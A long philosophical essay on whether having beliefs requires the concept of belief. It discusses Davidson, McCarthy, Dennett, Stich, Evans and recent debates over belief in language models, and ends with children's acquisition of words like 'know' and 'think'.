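The weak point is the step from changing a belief to noticing the change. A dog that has watched its ball roll under a sofa might push its nose under, find nothing, and go to look behind the sofa. To do this, the dog needs to compare what it expected under the sofa with what it found there. Both of these states are about the space under the sofa, and the dog doesn't obviously need a third state about its expectation. It only has to recognize that the ball isn't there, whereas Davidson, after turning out his pocket, also recognizes that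 his earlier belief was wrong.

Davidson's argument needs a single sense of "surprise" in which every believer can be surprised and surprise requires the concept of belief. If surprise means a disappointed expectation, probably every believer is liable to it, but it doesn't require the concept of belief. If it means the discovery that one was wrong, it does require the concept, but Davidson gives no good reason to think that every believer must be capable of it.

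Davidson discussed Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up without company or language. One day Arthur finds a piece of shiny metal that he can't hammer into shape, even after heating it. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles wood on the fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts, but objected that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begged the question. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to hold that Arthur isn't surprised, whatever he does with the metal.

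In a later essay, "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson gave a second reason for the premise. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees and snakes, but he argued that they lack the concept *cat*, because having it involves understanding that one might take something for a cat when it isn't one. The child with the sock seemed to have something close to this understanding, and iron seemed to lack it. But she can correct "black" to "blue" at the window without thinking of "black" as something she believed, so the example leaves the same gap as the coin.

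The philosopher David Beisecker questioned the whole strategy. He found Davidson's defence of the second and third premises too compressed to be convincing, and Roger Fellows's new arguments for them did not persuade him. He also doubted that the concept of belief deserves such special significance. The example of the dog and its ball gives some support to this doubt. If believers differ from missiles in that they can correct their own mistakes, we should look for that ability, and whether a system that has it also has the concept of belief is a further question.

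### Triangulation

Davidson based the third premise on the idea of objective truth. Having the concept of belief means having the idea of a state that can be right or wrong, and therefore of a world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Conversation requires this idea, since two people who disagree about the coin must both be thinking of the same pocket. Davidson also had to show that only conversation could provide this idea, and he admitted that he did not know how. He offered an analogy instead. If he were fixed to one spot, he could tell an object's direction but often not its distance. Because he can move, he can take a second bearing and work out the distance. He suggested that we get our sense of an objective world from a similar triangle, formed by an object and two creatures who can talk to each other.

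In "The Second Person", Davidson turned this *triangulation* into an argument about what thoughts are about. When a dog salivates at the ringing of a bell, we say that it is responding to the bell, although the same vibrations in the air near its ears, or the same activity in its nerves, would produce the same response without any bell. Davidson says we pick out the bell because we naturally group the ringings together, and also the dog's responses, and because the bell is a common cause of our responses and the dog's. Similarly, when a child says "table" in front of tables and a teacher rewards her, the table is the common cause of what both of them do. If the child were alone, he thinks, there would be no answer to the question of what she was responding to, rather than an answer that was merely difficult for us to find.

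This is also true of the dog, so it does not amount to thought. Davidson adds that the child has the concept of a table only if she recognises that she and another creature are responding to the same thing. He thinks each can know this about the other only if they communicate.

Adina Roskies makes two objections in *Davidson on Believers* (2015). First, triangulation doesn't seem to require spoken language, since two creatures might direct each other to an object by acting on it together. Second, a child who triangulates with her teacher must already take the teacher to be part of the world outside her, so she can't get the idea of that world from triangulating.

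A single creature might also be able to take several bearings on an object by itself. A dog that hears a bell, sees it and then walks round it receives different vibrations and has different nerve activity each time, while the bell stays the same. If the dog treats these as encounters with one thing, that is some reason to say that it is responding to the bell, even if nobody else is there. Davidson could reply that we are the ones who class the encounters together, but the dog also does so in its behaviour.

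### What conversation with a machine can show

Davidson applied these ideas to computers in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. In Davidson's simplified version, the interrogator questions a single object to decide whether it thinks. Davidson had no objection in principle to the idea of thinking machines. He said that being made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice would make no difference to a creature's capacity for thought, provided the material could do the same work.

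Suppose that the object answers in fluent English. Davidson thinks the interrogator can conclude that thought must be responsible for the answers. They are grammatical, fit the questions and one another, and seem to show knowledge of the world, which could hardly be an accident. But the thought may be that of a programmer who understood English, worked out how the words connect with things, and then gave the machine only connections between words. The machine would then mean nothing by its answers, even though they had a meaning. Further typing can't rule this out, because the interrogator never sees how the machine's words relate to anything except other words.

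Davidson would therefore let the interrogator see the machine and watch it respond to things they both perceive. This is the triangle of child, teacher and table again, and it makes the machine's body important. A short observation would not be enough, because the builder might have installed sensors and a program that make the machine produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes near. Davidson held that a machine that has never had anything to do with dogs can't mean *dog* by the word. We can usually assume that a person learned the word through encounters with dogs, but with a machine we have to know or observe its history.

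In "Representation and Interpretation", from the same year, he applied this principle to an imaginary case. If lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical copy of him, the copy would seem to recognise his friends and answer questions in English, but it would have no thoughts, because it would have no past dealings with anything. Many people will find this conclusion harder to believe than the principle, since the copy would behave just as Davidson did.

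In the same essay, Davidson applied the first premise to a computer that gives the time of an Alitalia flight from Turin to London. We can learn from it that the flight leaves on Tuesdays at 8:30, but the computer doesn't know this, since it doesn't know what a flight is or even that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson thought engineers could in principle add all this. But he said that until a system contains much of the basic information people have, we can't interpret it as having the information about the departure time, even though the time is represented in it.

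Today's language models can readily explain what flights and Tuesdays are, which the timetable computer could not. If Davidson required only that, they might satisfy him. But his point about conversation still applies. Nobody programmed a model's verbal connections by hand, but the people who wrote its training text mostly knew what they were writing about, and their knowledge could explain its apt answers much as the programmer's knowledge does in his example. A model that answers questions about a photograph its user can also see provides a little of the evidence he wanted, but not much, because the user sees only a single exchange and knows hardly anything about how the model came to connect its words with such pictures.

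### Three readings of "the concept of belief"

Roskies accepts that the three premises would establish Davidson's conclusion if they were true. She argues that their truth depends on what he means by "the concept of belief" and considers three possible meanings.

On a *robust* reading, having the concept of belief involves being able to attribute false beliefs to other people, as in a false-belief task, and knowing what would lead someone to hold such a belief. Many psychologists think children acquire this ability only at around four. If so, the second premise is false, since younger children already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If infants have the ability before they can speak, the third premise is false. Roskies doubts that Davidson meant anything so demanding.

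A *deflationary* reading requires only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, which fits what Davidson says about surprise and objective truth. Roskies argues that the third premise is false on this reading too, because creatures without language can be surprised. Roskies cites a study in which Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen and then added a second toy while five-month-old infants watched. When Wynn lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that go against their expectations.

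Davidson could reply that the infants were merely startled, or that they changed their expectations without having any idea that they had been wrong. Looking times alone can't rule this out. But he would then have to give up his second premise. If an infant can expect two toys, find one and adjust without any concept of belief, then surprise is no reason to think that believers need that concept. If the infant's reaction is instead enough for having the concept, then the concept doesn't require language.

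Roskies's *intermediate* reading requires the ability to attribute representational states to oneself and others. If seeing counts as such a state, some animals without language appear to have this ability, since low-ranking primates go for food when a dominant animal can't see it. If the states must be beliefs, language may be necessary, because in 2015 Roskies found no compelling evidence that other animals attribute beliefs. On that reading, though, she sees no clear reason why a creature must attribute beliefs in order to have them. She concludes that the premises are all true only if "the concept of belief" means different things in different premises, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

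### What apes expect of a mistaken person

A year later, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) published new evidence on whether animals attribute beliefs in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eye movements. In one film, somebody in an ape costume attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man sees this and goes to fetch a stick. While he is away, the attacker leaves altogether. The man then comes back and walks towards the haystacks.

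In earlier clips, the apes had seen the man strike wherever the attacker was hiding. This time they knew both haystacks were empty, so they couldn't have looked at one as he approached because they thought the attacker was there. Of the 30 apes that looked clearly at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man had last seen the attacker. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, the costumed figure stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of 22 apes, 17 looked first at the box where the man would mistakenly expect the stone to be. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in sixty.

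The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might have been reacting to simple features of the films, such as colours and movements, without attributing anything to the man. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the apes did not show the same pattern. In 2019 Kano and colleagues tested another explanation, that apes learn rules about where people go after they have been out of view. They gave some apes experience with an opaque barrier and others with a similar-looking one they could see through. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look where the man would go if he believed the object had not moved. Since both groups watched the same film, a rule about visible behaviour can't easily explain the difference.

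Other critics accept that apes track what a person has or hasn't witnessed, but deny that they represent that person as believing something false. The samples were also fairly small, and researchers have had trouble repeating similar eye-tracking results with human children. The experiments therefore make it less likely that the concept of belief requires language, but they don't refute the third premise.

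### A weaker conclusion about evidence

Couto reads Davidson more charitably, as showing only that we could never confirm that a creature without language has thoughts. This is probably Davidson's best defence. It suits the example of the oak, where nothing the dog does would show whether it thinks of the tree as the oldest in sight, and it doesn't depend on the argument from surprise. But it doesn't fit Davidson's statements that a creature cannot have a thought without language, and that we can go on explaining animals' behaviour by attributing beliefs to them while recognising that they have none. Roskies suspects that he confused what we can confirm about a creature with what it can have, because he tended to think that a creature has beliefs if we ought to interpret it as having them. Couto's reading also gives up the reflective requirement, since a claim about what we could confirm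 isn't a claim about what a believer must have.

### The readings applied to a language model

If the reflective requirement holds on the robust reading, a language model has beliefs only if it can work out what a mistaken person would think and do. Its scores on false-belief tasks are relevant, but they can't establish whether it has beliefs. A three-year-old who fails these tasks can still believe that her ball is in the box, and a model that fails may likewise have beliefs. Passing meets a necessary condition, but Davidson would still ask about the model's history and its interactions with the world.

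The deflationary reading requires the model to appreciate that things may not be as it takes them to be. Suppose it writes that the meeting is on Tuesday, then opens a newer email and writes "Thursday". So far it has done no more than the dog at the sofa. Writing "I was wrong about Tuesday" seems to go further, but a model might have learned to write this whenever somebody contradicts it, even mistakenly. It would be better evidence if the model stood by Tuesday until it had a good reason to change, and then also corrected whatever it had based on Tuesday, such as its offer to book a taxi for that day.

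The intermediate reading requires the model to keep track of what it and other people take to be true. If Ana hasn't opened the newer email, the model should say that she still expects the meeting on Tuesday, and its user can check this by asking what Ana will do. The model should also be able to say that it expected the same until it read the email. This is harder to check, because "I thought it was Tuesday" is true only if the model once had that expectation, and the conversation might read the same if it never did.

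## Attributing beliefs without requiring concepts

Davidson would not say that the flight computer knew the departure time until it also knew a good deal about flights and Tuesdays. The American computer scientist John McCarthy had already taken the opposite approach in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He imagined a traveller who says that a booking program knows he wants to go to Boston and could give him a reservation, but won't. McCarthy held that such a statement is legitimate if it gives the same information about the program as it would about a person, and useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the program.

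Even a programmer with the complete code may find it useful to attribute beliefs to the program. She usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating it and its surroundings might take too long. It may be quicker to work out that the program has a false belief, then look in the code for the cause.

McCarthy attributed mental qualities to machines individually rather than as a package, because he thought the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". A machine could have beliefs, for instance, without having a sense of humour or beliefs about its beliefs. He was willing to attribute some mental qualities even to quite primitive machines, but he wanted conservative criteria for each quality. He also declined to answer objections that begin "Unless it also does X".

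The prerequisite view is an objection of this kind, in which X is mastering a web of other concepts. McCarthy's refusal is a sensible way to get on with the work, since critics can always think of another X, but it doesn't show that the prerequisite view is false. His criteria for belief are more informative.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy's definition has two parts. The first is a predicate, B(s, p), which means that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. In effect, B lists the sentences the machine believes in each state. Anybody can make up such a list, so the second part tests whether the list is good. McCarthy wrote this test as β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. He called the definition second-order because β applies to the predicate B and not directly to the machine's states. A good B attributes to the machine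 the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

If several lists pass the test, the machine believes only what they all agree on:

M believes p in state s ⇔ B(s, p) holds for every B such that β(W, M, B)

McCarthy didn't expect the lists that pass to differ much. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people hardly ever find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

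The simplest list for a thermostat has just three sentences, which describe the room as too cold, too hot or OK. Suppose the thermostat is set to 60 degrees. At 59 it believes the first sentence and turns on the heat, at 61 it believes the second and turns the heat off, and in between it believes the third and leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy also attributed to it the goal that the room should be OK. The table sets out his criteria for a good list and how well this one meets them.

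| Criterion | What a good list does | The thermostat's list |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Includes beliefs that obviously follow from others | The thermostat does no reasoning |
| Reasonable change | Changes because of earlier beliefs, messages or observations, and not too fast | Changes with the temperature reading |
| Consistency | Avoids contradictions as far as possible | Never gives the thermostat two of the sentences at once |
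| Rational action | Makes the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals | "Too cold" goes with turning on the heat |
| Communication | Includes what the machine asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying | The thermostat only sends commands |
| Introspection | Sometimes includes beliefs about what the machine knows or wants | None needed |
| Economy | Has no more beliefs than the behaviour calls for | Three sentences and a goal |

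*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* attributes to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy explains that the internal structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. We use the sentence to describe a state that needn't have separate parts for the room and the cold. He therefore rejects both the content requirement and the reflective requirement.

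McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without attributing beliefs to it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he found this way of talking helpful when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the hot water, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

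McCarthy's criteria still require some connections between beliefs. He says that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another, but they aren't quite independent, since a room can't be both too cold and too hot. The list of beliefs fits the thermostat only because its states exclude each other in the same way. If a faulty thermostat could be in both states at once, it would be hard to say what it believed about the room.

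The criterion of obvious consequences also matters. McCarthy mentions a slightly more complex list, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Suppose it believes the room is at 57 degrees and should be at 60. If this list is also good, we can still say the thermostat believes the room is too cold only if the new list includes that sentence too, as an obvious consequence of the other two. And this belief explains why the heat comes on only if the thermostat also has a goal for the room's temperature. McCarthy suggests that beliefs and goals may have to be defined together.

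McCarthy attributes each kind of mental quality separately, but he judges beliefs as a set. He requires only that the machine's states be related in ways that match the relations between our sentences. Unlike Sellars and Brandom, he doesn't require the machine to grasp how its beliefs are connected.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general account of when this way of talking is justified. In "True Believers" (1981) he described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act rationally on them. We can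 easily predict that a chess computer will protect its queen, but nobody could play against it by calculating the currents in its circuits. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer.

Dennett's and McCarthy's criteria do not make everything a believer. Dennett considered attributing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The attribution correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but it adds no predictive power because we knew that already. Under McCarthy's economy criterion, a stone has no beliefs either.

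Dennett also noticed that saying a thermostat's beliefs are about the cold is rather arbitrary, because the same mechanism, with a different sensor and switch, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it more ways to find out about the room, such as a camera that can spot people shivering, and more ways to respond, such as ordering fuel. It would then suit fewer other jobs, and there would be better reason to say it has beliefs about a cold room. Dennett thought there was no particular moment in this process when the device would begin to represent the world.

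This gives even a defender of the piecemeal view a reason to care about connections. McCarthy can describe a simple thermostat's belief with whatever sentence is convenient. A more specific sentence, such as "The room is too cold for the baby", would be right only for a machine that behaved differently when a baby was in the room.

### Mrs T

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the American philosopher Stephen Stich described Mrs T, who had lost most of these connections. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her when she was young, and for most of her life she could talk about it at length. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people die of it.

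Stich thought it clear that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, and most people who hear the story will probably agree. Yet she could still say the sentence, and presumably her brain still stored it. If we had told her that McKinley was buried in Ohio if he was assassinated, she might even have concluded that he was buried in Ohio. That inference would have been weak evidence that she believed the sentence, since anyone can reason the same way with a word they have never heard before.

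Someone who rejects the content requirement could reply that Mrs T's illness destroyed this belief along with the others, so losing the others isn't what ended it. This is possible, but we know nothing about the state of her brain. We stop attributing the belief because of what she can't tell us about death and assassination, which suggests that connections to other beliefs are part of what we look for.

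Mrs T could certainly forget the assassin's name, or that McKinley came from Ohio, and still believe that McKinley was assassinated. Forgetting that assassinated people are dead is much more serious. Which facts she forgets therefore matters, as well as how many, but there doesn't seem to be an exact point at which she lost the belief. Stich thought that when we say somebody believes something, we are comparing their state with the one that would lead us to say that thing sincerely ourselves, and that how similar the two must be depends on our purpose. A doctor testing Mrs T's recall might say that she still knows what happened to McKinley, but a historian looking for witnesses wouldn't.

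Attributing beliefs to an AI system could require that it has mastered other concepts even if there is no sharp line for how much mastery is enough. Similarly, some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

McCarthy's criteria partly explain why we might attribute a belief to the thermostat but not to Mrs T, even though she knows much more. Attributing a belief to the thermostat explains when the heat comes on. Attributing one to Mrs T would explain only why she says the sentence, and it is simpler to suppose that she remembers it. Mrs T also uses the word "assassinated" herself, so we can't excuse her from understanding it, as we can the thermostat, by saying that the structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to hers.

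A language model that writes "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday" is more like Mrs T than the thermostat in this respect. The sentence alone is weak evidence of the belief. The evidence is stronger if the model also turns down a lunch on Tuesday, moves the reminder and works out that Ana, who is away until Wednesday, will miss the meeting.

### Recombining thoughts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more limited requirement that is easier to state exactly. According to his *Generality Constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. If a child can think that the ball is wet and that the box is heavy, she can also think that the ball is heavy and that the box is wet, even if she believes neither. Evans made an exception for combinations that don't make sense, such as a ball that is a prime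 number.

His reason was that a thought draws on separate abilities. When the child thinks that the ball is wet, she uses an ability to think about the ball and an ability to think of things as wet. She can also use the first to think that the ball is heavy, and the second to think that the box is wet. The requirement is limited because it concerns only concepts the child already has. It doesn't specify how much she must know about water or require her to have the concept of belief.

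McCarthy's thermostat technically satisfies Evans's constraint, because the sentences describing its beliefs are all about the room and there is nothing to recombine. But if McCarthy is right that the structure of these sentences belongs only to our language, the thermostat has no separate abilities to think about the room and about being too cold, so it doesn't have thoughts in Evans's sense. Evans could still allow that it has simpler states that carry information, as he did for perception.

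Mrs T, on the other hand, probably satisfies the constraint. If she can say that McKinley was assassinated and that Lincoln was tall, she can very likely say that Lincoln was assassinated and McKinley was tall. If she still lacks the belief about McKinley, being able to recombine concepts isn't enough for having them. It may not be necessary either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that even a bee could have concepts if it can combine each with some others, though not all.

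Language models do well on a verbal version of this test, in which anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" should also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, are almost perfect at artificial tests that put familiar words into new positions in familiar structures. Standard transformers failed almost completely when the structures were new, for instance when a sentence had more nested prepositional phrases than any in training. Later researchers traced some of these failures to quirks in the tests, and when they removed the quirks, the models improved considerably.

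Researchers have also found a mechanism in language models that keeps track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding matching vectors to the activations for both. This is closer to what Evans required, because it suggests that the model handles the thing and the attribute separately, then connects them. But it is evidence of recombined thoughts only if the model's processing of sentences amounts to thinking.

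### Evidence from a shared world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) describes Alice asking Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice says that both of them knew. She is taking the intentional stance, as people do when they say their phone thinks they are in the car park. But he denies that BOT really has beliefs.

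Shanahan argues that a system can't have beliefs about Burundi, or anything else in the world we share, unless it can tell truth from falsehood, which involves changing its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody who has been there or think the matter through. A language model by itself only works out which words are likely to come next, so Shanahan grants that it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but not that it believes anything. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a larger system built around the model has beliefs. The case that it does is stronger if the system can consult outside sources, and stronger still if it checks its guesses against an image and learns not to repeat the false ones.

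The argument about the model by itself doesn't account for the possibility that a network comes to track what is true because doing so helps it predict text. The requirement that a believer be able to respond to evidence is more persuasive, and some systems now come closer to meeting it than BOT did. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools that write a program, test it and change it if a test fails. The test results don't depend on which words the model assigns high probability, so the agent does correct itself by evidence, within the limited setting of its files.

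The philosopher Grace Helton has defended a similar requirement. She argues that believers ought to give up a belief given strong evidence against it, and that people are only obliged to do what they can do, so anything that has beliefs must be able to change its mind. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before people use it, which might seem to rule this out. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still change its mind within a conversation, and that although it forgets the change afterwards, people often forget things too. But a person who forgets why she changed her mind doesn't usually return to her old opinion. The reply therefore works better for what a model believes during a conversation than for anything it believes permanently.

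Shanahan adds that BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people can. He is asking when a system's sentence expresses a belief, so this condition is closer to the word requirement. If it were a condition on having beliefs, it would exclude dogs and infants. So in addition to the single belief, he requires a general ability to check and correct beliefs and, for a system that talks, some mastery of truth and error.

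### Patterns of behaviour

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a broad pattern of dispositions. Somebody who believes that a meeting is on Tuesday will tend to say so when asked, and to keep Tuesday free. If she learns that Ana is away that day, she will tend to conclude that Ana will miss the meeting. If a colleague says it is on Thursday, she will tend to feel surprised. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (having to do with conscious experience).

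People can fit such a pattern to different degrees. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old roommate's surname may be able to pick it out of a list but not recall it unaided. On Schwitzgebel's account, such a person is in between believing and not believing, and no further fact would settle the matter. His account fits Mrs T's decline, since at some stage it would have been misleading to say either that she believed McKinley was assassinated or that she didn't.

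A language model might have the behavioral and cognitive dispositions associated with a belief without the conscious ones. Schwitzgebel suggests saying that some AI systems have "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to a conscious aspect, so that we don't have to decide first whether they are conscious. Having a belief* requires many related dispositions, including dispositions to draw conclusions, but it doesn't require the concept of belief.

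Stalnaker, who suggested that a child can half believe something, defined belief without reference to experience. He held that people believe that P if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. A belief about the meeting therefore requires at least one desire, such as wanting to attend. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this definition and several more demanding theories to agents built on language models, and concludes that they can have beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories.

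Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure, because of the kind of action this type of theory requires. They don't regard the lack of a body as a serious obstacle, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. In one experiment they describe, researchers had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One of the models tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents follow much longer plans, but their goals come from the user's instructions, and they may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour also reflects several stages of training and layers of instruction that may conflict.

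The first of these points seems the least worrying, since an employee who books a room because her manager told her to still wants to book it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability. If slightly rewording a question makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say that any one set of beliefs and desires explains what it does.

They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess in one conversation needn't share the aims of the agent that writes a poem in another. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. McCarthy also allowed for lying, but his preference for economy is a useful check on this second reply. If we explain every inconsistency as a lie, nothing the model writes could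 count against the belief we attributed to it.

It is partly an empirical question how unstable models are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike some early ones, are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. It grants that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models believe anything.

### What goes on inside

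Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world. They argue that the models' internal states meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: they carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, belong to a structure that mirrors what they represent, and arose through a process of selection, in this case training.

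One of Millière and Buckner's main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the activations as if a square had changed, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the model was using this information. Millière and Buckner add that the model seems to rely on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one coherent picture of the board.

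The condition about structure bears most directly on the prerequisite view. In another study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, researchers gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, grids of numbers in which a single 1 marked a position. After seeing examples involving only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer questions about south and west. If a state represents north partly because of how it relates to the states for south, east and west, then no system could represent north without also representing other directions. This is a limited version of the content requirement, and it comes from a theory about internal states rather than the norms of conversation.

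Goldstein and Levinstein think that a belief must not only represent something but also guide action in a fairly stable way, together with desires. They leave open whether any state of a language model does this. They expect the question to be easier for someone who identifies beliefs with internal states, since researchers can examine everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

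### A leaner kind of belief

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think we can attribute beliefs to language models before these questions are settled, provided we are clear about what we mean. They defend *modest inflationism*, the view that we can attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge, which we can understand in undemanding terms, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

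Grzankowski and colleagues first answer two general arguments against attributing any mental states to these models. The first is that a model's successes are fragile. A student who does well only on his own tutor's arithmetic tests probably hasn't understood arithmetic, and a model that fails when a few details of a problem change may not have understood the problem. They reply that a failure often has another explanation. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in a few chunks rather than letter by letter. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark, and nobody concludes that they don't know the story.

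The other argument is that beliefs are superfluous because training or mechanism already explains what a model does. The reply is that an explanation in terms of next-word prediction or matrix multiplication would fit any output, so it doesn't tell us which output to expect, whereas saying that the model believes the meeting is on Tuesday does. These replies show that neither argument rules out beliefs in general, but they don't show that a particular model has any.

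Grzankowski and colleagues base their positive case on an account of belief from Fodor. A system has what they call an *F-belief* that P if it has an internal state with the content P that plays the usual causal role of a belief. They claim that F-beliefs are a real and simpler kind of mental state that is properly called belief, though they don't claim that this fully explains human belief, which may also involve self-awareness and emotion. They also treat people's readiness to say that chatbots believe things as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what the word covers. That evidence is weak because, as Shanahan's example of the phone shows, people say such things freely and don't always mean them literally.

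F-belief is also fairly demanding, since a belief usually leads to further beliefs and combines with desires to produce action. The thermostat's state plays a small part in producing action but leads to no further beliefs. To count as an F-belief, a model's state would have to do more than produce the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday". This account therefore requires a system to have other beliefs and some desires, but not any concept of belief, truth or error.

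Grzankowski and colleagues also note that it is hard to decide how much to include in the definition of belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when they encounter evidence against their beliefs. A system without feelings has no beliefs if that discomfort is part of what belief is, but it may have them if the discomfort merely accompanies belief in people. A defender of the prerequisite view must likewise decide which of the concepts that accompany human beliefs are essential to them. The case of Mrs T gives some reason to think that some are, since we stop attributing the belief about McKinley to her when she no longer connects it with his death. But we would still attribute it to someone who remembered all about the assassination and had lost only the word "believe".

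## How children come to understand words for mental states

A two-year-old hardly ever says "think", although she talks about balls, boxes and what she wants. By five she can explain that her brother looked in the wrong box because he thought the ball was still there. On one account, she first masters the concepts that "think" presupposes and then learns the word. Jones's neighbours in Sellars's story follow that order, since they can talk about rain, truth and unobserved causes before they talk about thoughts, but Sellars didn't offer the story as a description of children. On another account, she starts using the word with little understanding and acquires the related concepts as she uses it.

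### The first words

Psychologists have looked for the first mental-state words in recordings of everyday speech. In 1983 Marilyn Shatz, Henry Wellman and Sharon Silber published a study of one boy's speech over more than a year and shorter recordings of a group of two-year-olds. They set aside phrases that might not refer to a mental state. A child who says "You know what?" may only want attention, and one who says "I don't know" may only want an adult to stop asking. The most convincing evidence came from contrasts, as when a child says she thought her sock was in the drawer but it's on the bed. By this standard, some children began to refer to mental states in the second half of their third year.

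Bartsch and Wellman (1995), in *Children talk about the mind*, examined more than 200,000 samples of talk from ten children aged two to five. The children talked about what people want well before they talked about what people believe. According to Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, children first use words for desires and emotions at around 18 months, when they typically have about 50 words. They begin to talk about knowing and not knowing about six months later, but still rarely use "think". De Villiers and de Villiers (2025) note in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* that children seldom attribute a thought to somebody else before they are three or three and a half, and that the early "I think it's a dog" may mean no more than "Maybe it's a dog".

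The strict standard may leave out some real references to knowledge. In an experiment Zimmer describes, researchers asked children aged 28 to 37 months to name objects, some real and some invented. The children said "I don't know", or asked for information, more often when the object was invented. They can't have been using the phrase only to escape questions, because then they would have said it equally often about both kinds of object.

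Children may learn "want" before "think" partly because its grammar is easier. In "Anna wanted him to play in the garden", the words after "wanted" are neither true nor false. In "Anna thought he was playing in the garden", the words after "thought" make a claim that may be false. Three-year-olds have trouble with sentences like the second even when they aren't about thoughts. If Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep, they can say what she told him to do. But if Anna *said* he was playing in the garden when he was asleep, and someone asks what she said he was doing, they answer "sleeping".

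### "Know" and "think"

To understand "know" and "think", a child has to grasp that "know", unlike "think", implies that the claim is true. *Contextual Constraints on Usage of Cognitive Words* (Hall, Scholnick and Hughes, 1987) lists other distinctions that a child has to learn. Someone who knows something takes it to be so, someone who guesses is unsure, and someone who pretends takes it not to be so. "Know" also differs from "see", because other people can watch someone looking at a thing but can't watch her knowing it. Three-year-olds had begun to make these distinctions, but Hall and colleagues warned that the same word can cover several of them, so it is hard to tell which ones a child has grasped.

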